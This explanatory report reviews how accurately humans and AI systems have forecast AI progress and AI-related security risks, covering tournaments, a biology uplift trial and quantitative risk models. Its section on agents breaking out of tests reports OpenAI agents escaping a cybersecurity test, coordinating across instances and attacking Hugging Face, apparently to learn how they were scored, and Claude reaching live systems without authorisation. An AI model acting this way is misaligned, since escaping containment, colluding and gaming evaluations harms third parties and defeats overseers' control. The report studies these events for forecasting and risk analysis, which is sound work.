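The baseline models would have been more accurate if they had copied the figure they were given. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than that figure, and Dominus found none that was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Their scores are some evidence of skill beyond copying, but the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

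### AI systems against current human forecasters

Metaculus provides a fairer contest by giving both sides the same new questions and hiding the humans' answers from the AI systems. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions in early 2026. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the AI team's score is

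100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score therefore means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, meaning it typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25, or about 1% less. By summer the average was −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12, so adding weaker forecasters without weighting them made the team worse.

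On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open four-month tournament, for the first time. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to "exhibition results". The Metaculus matches against professionals are better evidence, and in those, AI systems perform close to the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

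AI forecasts of related events can still contradict each other. A system might give a higher probability to an attack that costs over $1 billion than to one that costs over $100 million. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and reconcile them. On questions from ForecastBench, the second model cut the paper's measures of contradiction by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9%. The improved accuracy suggests some contradictions came from mistakes in reasoning, which a single question would not have revealed.

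### What this means for AI-related crises

Forecasters have shown skill mainly on questions with near deadlines and many precedents. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are short-term. Questions about AI-related crises often concern events that have never happened, with no market probability to start from. Forecasting these crises resembles forecasting new wars, which is also hard, but there are even fewer past cases to use.

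Splitting the question in two can help when AI would worsen a conflict that has other causes. Suppose there is an 8% chance that two rival states exchange strikes next year and, if they do, a 10% chance that AI plays a substantial part. The chance of an AI-related crisis of this kind is then 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%. Forecasters have a track record of estimating the first probability, but they have few past cases for estimating the second, and even the fabricated video of May 2025 is a debatable one. If the 10% should have been 50%, the 0.8% estimate is too low by a factor of five, even if the 8% is accurate.

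Conflict models are less useful for a crisis that AI starts, because the countries involved may have no recent history of violence. For example, an AI agent might break into a military network and the victim might blame a foreign government. Tournament forecasters can consider how such a mistake might happen, but their probabilities would rest on judgement. These forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

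Organizers could ask more often about smaller events that might precede a crisis, such as whether any government will publicly blame an AI agent for an intrusion this quarter. AI forecasting systems make this affordable. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agency could then build a record of scored forecasts within a year, though it would still have to judge how much each warning sign raises the risk of a crisis. Systems built on the same few language models may make the same mistakes.

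### Why governments have been slow to use them

Some governments run forecasting platforms. Martin reports that Britain has one called Cosmic Bazaar and that the RAND Forecasting Initiative advises the US government. The British government has also hired Mantic, an AI forecasting start-up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But the US intelligence agencies closed their internal prediction market in 2020, and fp21 finds that policymakers often ignore forecasts.

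Experience can make officials less willing to take advice. In an experiment that fp21 describes, forecasters with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore good advice from an algorithm, and they ended up less accurate. Scoring forecasts also threatens people whose authority rests on seniority, because it may show that a junior colleague or an outsider is more accurate. Ministries also usually work through a chain of command, and teams of forecasters tend to lose their advantage when organized that way.

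Officials also have good reason to be cautious about forecasts. Brookings' *Uncomfortable ground truths* warns that senior leaders may rely too heavily on predictions of human behaviour without understanding their limits. *Telling the Future* argues that a minister who hears that the risk of a crisis is 5% also needs to know what would raise or lower it. Tournaments have rarely asked forecasters about that.

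Conditional forecasts would be more useful for such decisions. A government could ask how likely an AI-assisted attack on its power grid would be with and without restrictions on access to a new model. The difference between the two forecasts may still mislead, because a government is more likely to impose restrictions when it already expects an attack. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one decision changed.

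## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The record of AI forecasts is much shorter than that of political forecasts, which goes back to the 1980s, and most of it concerns technical progress, not attacks or accidents. Metaculus ran one of the earlier large checks, on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The median of its users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100% scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50%, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.25, so the two methods improved on it by 17% and 27%. Metaculus also calculated that a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so 64 questions were too few to show whether the crowd was badly calibrated.

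Forecasting questions about AI can also take years to resolve. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, commissioned 111 such questions from Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions covered the next few years, and others covered risks up to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows how likely the two groups thought four AI results were that later came true.

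| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
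| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. They were not independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The errors in the table therefore look more like one large mistake about the speed of that improvement than four separate mistakes.

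Superforecasters predicted climate technology more accurately than experts did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute also reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

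Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the four AI results, so its good average came from other questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

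The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserved more trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and the risks they gave for 2100. These data don't support distrusting superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk because they underrated AI on mathematics, or trusting those estimates because superforecasters have good records elsewhere. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

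### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A second test involved people with much closer ties to AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast what would happen in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

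| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
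| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were generally good. The FrontierMath figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the participants on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The largest benchmark miss was on cybersecurity, where forecasters expected the score to rise by 27 percentage points and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen participants gave. Some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

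The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category in April.

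Epoch AI takes the 30% as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts make such weapons, but this is debatable because the question partly tested how cautious OpenAI would be. When OpenAI first applied the higher level for biology in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

By the end of 2025, revenue had reached $30.4 billion, almost twice what forecasters had expected. They started from a figure of $4.7 billion that dated partly from August 2024, when the true level at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

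People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One year's benchmark results therefore do little to settle the argument over longer timelines. The follow-up survey for 2026 closed to new forecasts in January, and its questions cover the period to the end of the year.

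Some other forecasts for 2026 can already be checked. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

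A reader pointed out in a comment below that article that the jump was based on only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score, not underlying ability.

Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences*, a list of predictions that Ren also published, was more successful. One prediction gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 agents would complete software tasks of eight hours or more at least half the time. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 met that condition a year early.

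Early results like these favour people who expected fast progress. A question about whether AI will reach some level by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Until the deadline, a forecast can therefore be shown to be too slow but not too fast.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Unlike test scores, data on how much AI helps people do dangerous things are scarce, and the best public evidence comes from one randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to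 use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to predict the results on wet lab skill uplift before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts.

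| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups | – |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters were almost right about how often novices would succeed without AI, but every group overestimated how often they would succeed with it. Chance is unlikely to explain the error in the overall forecast. If the true success rate with AI had been the forecast 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. If it had been the superforecasters' 16%, that result would occur about 0.4% of the time.

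The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they misjudged novices. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The differences between groups are uncertain because the study had only 17 virologists, though the groups ranked in the same order in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples.

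The trial gives much weaker evidence about how much AI multiplies the success rate, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, higher than most of the forecasters expected. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

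Other measures in the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better at keeping human cells alive (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), although the difference just missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is close to that estimate, and the superforecasters' ratio of 2 is within the range.

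The trial is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a newer model. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but they had to stop after eight weeks, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

After learning the trial's outcome, 65 forecasters answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that their earlier expectations were too high, and a repeat could easily show that these low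 figures were an overcorrection.

### Test scores and practical effects

These records suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what people will achieve with it. The laboratory trial is an example of overestimation. The 2022 tournament, the LiveCodeBench forecast and Cybench are examples of underestimation, as is a 2025 study of biological risk, in which most experts expected AI to match specialists on a written virology test years after it had already done so.

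Revenue is the main counterexample to the supposed rule that forecasts are too low for AI test scores and too high for practical effects. It measures what customers will pay for AI in practice, and even forecasters who were enthusiastic about AI predicted only about half the true figure. SWE-bench Verified is a smaller exception, because the median forecast of its scores was too high. Using the rule to correct these forecasts would have made both less accurate.

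The overestimate in the laboratory trial may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Forecasters also had no past data on how often beginners complete these laboratory tasks, while those predicting benchmark results could extrapolate from earlier scores. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of data makes forecasts of real-world effects worse. If the shortage is the cause, measuring practical effects repeatedly would improve the forecasts more than choosing different forecasters.

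One trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. It covered one kind of misuse and one generation of models, and only nine people completed the core tasks. A similar trial of beginners attempting a network intrusion might give a very different result, because AI can carry out many computer tasks itself but cannot do hands-on laboratory work.

### Security questions in the RAND archive

Few organizations have asked the public for scored forecasts on AI and security. One was the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and moved again in 2024 to RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. The initiative drew 3,433 forecasters and published 409 questions, and its archive contains the 298 that it scored.

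Its AI forecasts were meant to cover the initiative's theme of global competition, including research, chips and skilled workers. A typical question from 2022, *In Stanford University's 2022 AI Report, what percentage of new US resident*, was about the ethnic background of people with new AI doctorates. Such questions can matter for policy, but a good record on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting attacks.

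The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked in December 2025 whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 4%. RAND resolved the question as "no", so the final forecast had a Brier score of 0.0016.

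That excellent score comes from the last forecast before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. A forecaster certain that no qualifying attack had happened would have given a probability close to zero by then, so much of the 4% may have reflected doubt about how RAND would classify incidents that had already occurred.

Under the criteria, an AI-written phishing message could count as substantial use of AI, and a two-hour outage could count as significant disruption. But a government, a major security company or a similar body also had to link the attack to a state. Attacks by criminals did not count, nor did attacks on Poland or Spain, which are not on RAND's list of G20 countries. The "no" therefore does not rule out damaging attacks involving AI during those six months.

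Forecasters on other sites have also given low probabilities to spectacular attacks, and outcomes so far have matched their expectations. Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The community of 84 forecasters put the probability at about 1%, and it did not happen. State of AI, a yearly report which gives no probabilities, predicted that an AI-driven attack would cause an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, but this had not happened by July 2026. A few correct "no" answers are not enough to tell whether the true risk was 1% or 5%.

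### How wording decides the result

In one LEAP survey, an event that resembled the one being forecast did not count. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028.

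The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) included a survey question about restrictions on the initial release of AI models. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The report left the question open because Anthropic had already released both models. If the question had covered restrictions on access, it could have resolved "yes" within days, provided the institute accepted that the order was made on safety grounds.

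Leaving the question open was correct, since changing criteria after an event would make scores meaningless. But a minister who remembered only "a 50% chance of government restrictions by 2030" would have misunderstood the forecast. Some forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication. The June order fits their reasoning well, although if the question had been worded more loosely, the order would have made their dates look wrong.

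Secrecy makes forecasts about military AI hard to check. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), Metaculus' professional forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. Either case would count only if public reports confirmed it by 2038.

One forecaster's reasoning shows how much depends on that last condition. This person thought China more likely than the United States to do it, at 70% against 60%, but also thought that China would be better at keeping it secret. Multiplying by the chance of public confirmation gave

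United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%

China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%

A reader who saw only the final probabilities would get the order of the two countries wrong.

None of these forecasts can be fully scored yet, because a question can be settled before its deadline only if the event happens. The same project gave a 27% chance of deadly Chinese military action in contested territory before 2028, 19% for a US–Chinese air or naval incident, 8% for a Chinese nuclear test and 5% for China abandoning its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The question about nuclear command systems may stay open until 2038, long after any decision the forecast could inform.

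### Forecasts of agents breaking out of tests

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-known test of whether forecasters foresaw a serious AI security event. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out and attacked Hugging Face's systems. They were working on a challenge called ExploitGym and combined several methods of attack, including stolen credentials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test scored them.

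Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a partner's test environment and gained unauthorized access to an organization's live systems.

Forecasters had considered events of this kind years earlier. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 95% chance that someone would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorized access to another computer before 2033. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site (*Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*), stood at 88% in April 2025. On Metaculus, 29 people had given a 5% chance of the same event happening before 2025, and that question resolved "no".

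Forecasters were less successful at predicting the date. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) collected forecasts of when an AI would gain access to systems outside its designated environment. The question opened in May 2025, and in July the median answer from 14 forecasters was July 2028. By November, there were 16 forecasters, with a median of November 2028 and a 25% chance by April 2027. If the Hugging Face break-in meets the question's criteria, it came more than two years before the November 2028 median and nine months before April 2027. The forecasters would then have expected the event too late, as the tournament's forecasters did with the mathematics medal.

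The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, was more detailed. Its *Security Forecast* estimated the chances, through 2027, that a fictional company's best models could take over computing equipment or copy themselves to outside servers. The Hugging Face agents attacked another company's systems, which is a related but different act.

The incident might not count under some similar questions. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed system "used in the real world, not just a lab demo". The OpenAI agents were being tested, although they broke into a real company. Other questions remain unresolved. In 2023, 43 people gave a median date of May 2024 for Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, which asked about significant real-world harm by an AI agent. Two years after forecasting closed,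 nobody had resolved it.

Before the incident, the Institute for Security and Technology had named possible warning signs of loss of control, such as agents acquiring resources without permission. These signs can help an investigator recognize what is happening, but the institute gave no date or probability, so they cannot support the "we knew" in the title of its article.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 111 current and former national security officials, officers and specialists, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. A third expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. Forty per cent thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths by 2050. The third and the 40% are shares of respondents, not probabilities that the group gave to these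 events.

The survey's lead author said in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that the recent loss-of-control incidents had all happened after the survey closed. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended two days before the survey closed, and the company disclosed it a day after. The practitioners were therefore answering without knowing about an attack that had already happened, which is common in security forecasting but rare in weather forecasting.

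### Questions nobody asked

Accuracy figures cover only the questions that somebody wrote. Suppose a tournament asks 50 questions about security events, the forecasters say 3% each time, and none of the events happens. Their Brier score is 0.0009. Now suppose that two serious events occur that year which no question covered. If the organizers had asked about them and the forecasters had again said 3%, the score would have been

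(50 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.97²) / 52 = 0.037

This is about 40 times worse, although the forecasters' judgement is the same in both cases. The second figure is unfair too, because it adds questions only about events that happened. A fair set would also include the many similar surprises that people might have imagined but that did not happen.

Question writers leave gaps because they prefer subjects with public data and clear answers, which favours benchmarks over intrusions, and because they have to imagine how harm might occur. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that restrictions on access had probably made the most capable models helpful to cyber defence overall, but the incident did not require a malicious user. Questions about which criminals would obtain a model would not have covered it.

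Few people answered the questions about break-outs. By November 2025, 16 people had answered the one about access to outside systems, while 421 took part in the survey that was mostly about benchmarks. Another Metaculus question, *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), showed 19%, based on three forecasters. With so few people, one new forecaster can move the estimate substantially, and errors are unlikely to cancel out.

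Organizers could measure the gaps in their forecasting questions by asking an independent group to list the past year's most serious AI security events, then counting how many an earlier question had covered. This coverage rate would be worth reporting alongside the Brier score. The questions would need to be specific, because one as broad as "Will anything go wrong with AI?" would cover every event without helping anyone prepare. AI systems could fill some gaps by writing questions with little human effort, but they may rely on the same published concerns as human writers and miss the same events.

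## Risk models built from attack steps and expert estimates

A forecaster who gives one probability for an AI-assisted attack has to weigh the attackers, their tools, the victims' defences and the likely damage all at once. Risk modellers estimate these separately and combine the estimates. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and in December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published two papers that apply the method to AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers but does not define the term.

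### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method. The analyst first defines a scenario by naming a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. They count 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks, so the analyst keeps a few that are realistic and likely to change with AI, most of which have precedents.

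The next step is to divide the scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success gets the most detail. The analyst divides the attack into stages that must all succeed, such as entering a network and reaching valuable data. If the probability of each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, then

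chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an attack has five stages, and each has a 50% chance of success once the attacker reaches it, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance of success. Raising the chance at each stage to 60% raises the overall chance to 7.8%, about 2.5 times as much. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, and each successful attack causes $200,000 in damage. At 50% per stage, the expected harm is 1,000 × 3.1% × $200,000, or about $6 million a year. At 60%, it is about $16 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the expected harm reaches $31 million, five times the original figure, even though no single input has more than doubled.

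In the third step, the analyst estimates every quantity for a world without AI, using incident records and reports from police and security companies. A specialist then reviews the numbers. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This does not show that the other nine estimates were right.

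The fourth step is to choose a test of AI ability and rank its tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, experts answer the question "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is an attacker with full access to it to complete this stage?" They answer it for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a curve that converts test results into probabilities. When a company releases a better model, the analyst can read a new estimate off the curve without asking the experts again. The curve is the weakest part of the method because there is no data linking these test results to attackers' success.

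Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons, with superforecasters questioning them, and revise their estimates privately.

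In the last step, a computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average losses. It doesn't include the chance variation that makes one year much worse than another, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

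### Shared errors and omitted routes

Suppose a model multiplies the probabilities of five stages, and experts typically miss the true probability of each stage by a factor of 1.2, as when they say 50% and the truth is 60%. If the five errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the errors share a cause, such as underestimating AI in general, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. With ten stages, the factors would be about 1.8 and 6.2.

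The stages themselves can also share causes. Suppose half of all targets have strong defences, where each stage succeeds 30% of the time, and half have weak ones, where each stage succeeds 70% of the time. The average for every stage is 50%, but the chance of a complete attack is

(0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵) / 2 = 8.5%

This is 2.7 times the 3.1% that comes from multiplying the averages. Multiplying the estimates still gives the right answer if the experts allow for the fact that attackers who pass the early stages have mostly met weak defences. Their estimates would then have to rise from 50% for the first stage to 58% for the second and 69% by the fifth. Murray and colleagues do ask experts to assume success at the previous stage, but few people could make that adjustment accurately by intuition.

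Analysts can model the connections explicitly, but the work grows quickly as they add more quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

Omitted routes make the estimate too low. If an attacker can try several independent routes with chances of success r₁, r₂ and so on, then

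chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Adding a second route with the same 3.1% chance nearly doubles the total, to 6.2%. Modellers can include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. With one route, a 2% leak would raise the total from 3.1% to 5.1%.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, suggest that many current models therefore give lower bounds on the total risk. Other simplifications push the estimates up. SaferAI's cyber models, for example, assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Nobody has measured these opposing errors, so it isn't clear whether the totals are too low or too high.

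### The cyber models and who supplied their numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine took part. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

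The team compared a world without AI with two levels of AI ability. One was the best available in October 2025, and the other was a model that could solve every task in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. At the 2025 level, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing, and it rose further at the higher level. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others their success rate or the damage they did.

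Expected harm fell at the 2025 level for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated reason was that the AI tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But some of the fall came from the way the team calculated averages. For quantities such as ransom payments, they used

average = (low end + 4 × most likely value + high end) / 6

Suppose the baseline payment ranges from $100,000 to $1.5 million, with $200,000 most likely and an average of $400,000. For attacks with AI, Claude then gives a range of $100,000 to $340,000, with $220,000 both the most likely payment and the average. The average has fallen by 45% even though the most likely payment has risen by 10%. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the apparent fall is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

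Only the small-company scenario allowed a comparison between Claude and human experts. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the experts' figures, its total would be an eighth of theirs. The experts also expected much larger increases in harm than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

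The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Claude sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI model. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the dangers of AI models is circular, and could become a serious problem if future models recognize the purpose of the questions.

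Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues applied the same structure to AI companies' own safety limits, choosing many of the inputs themselves. Even the baseline is very uncertain. They assumed that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They considered the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

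### The 2025 biorisk study

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. With safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting what AI models will answer, the estimate fell back close to 0.3%.

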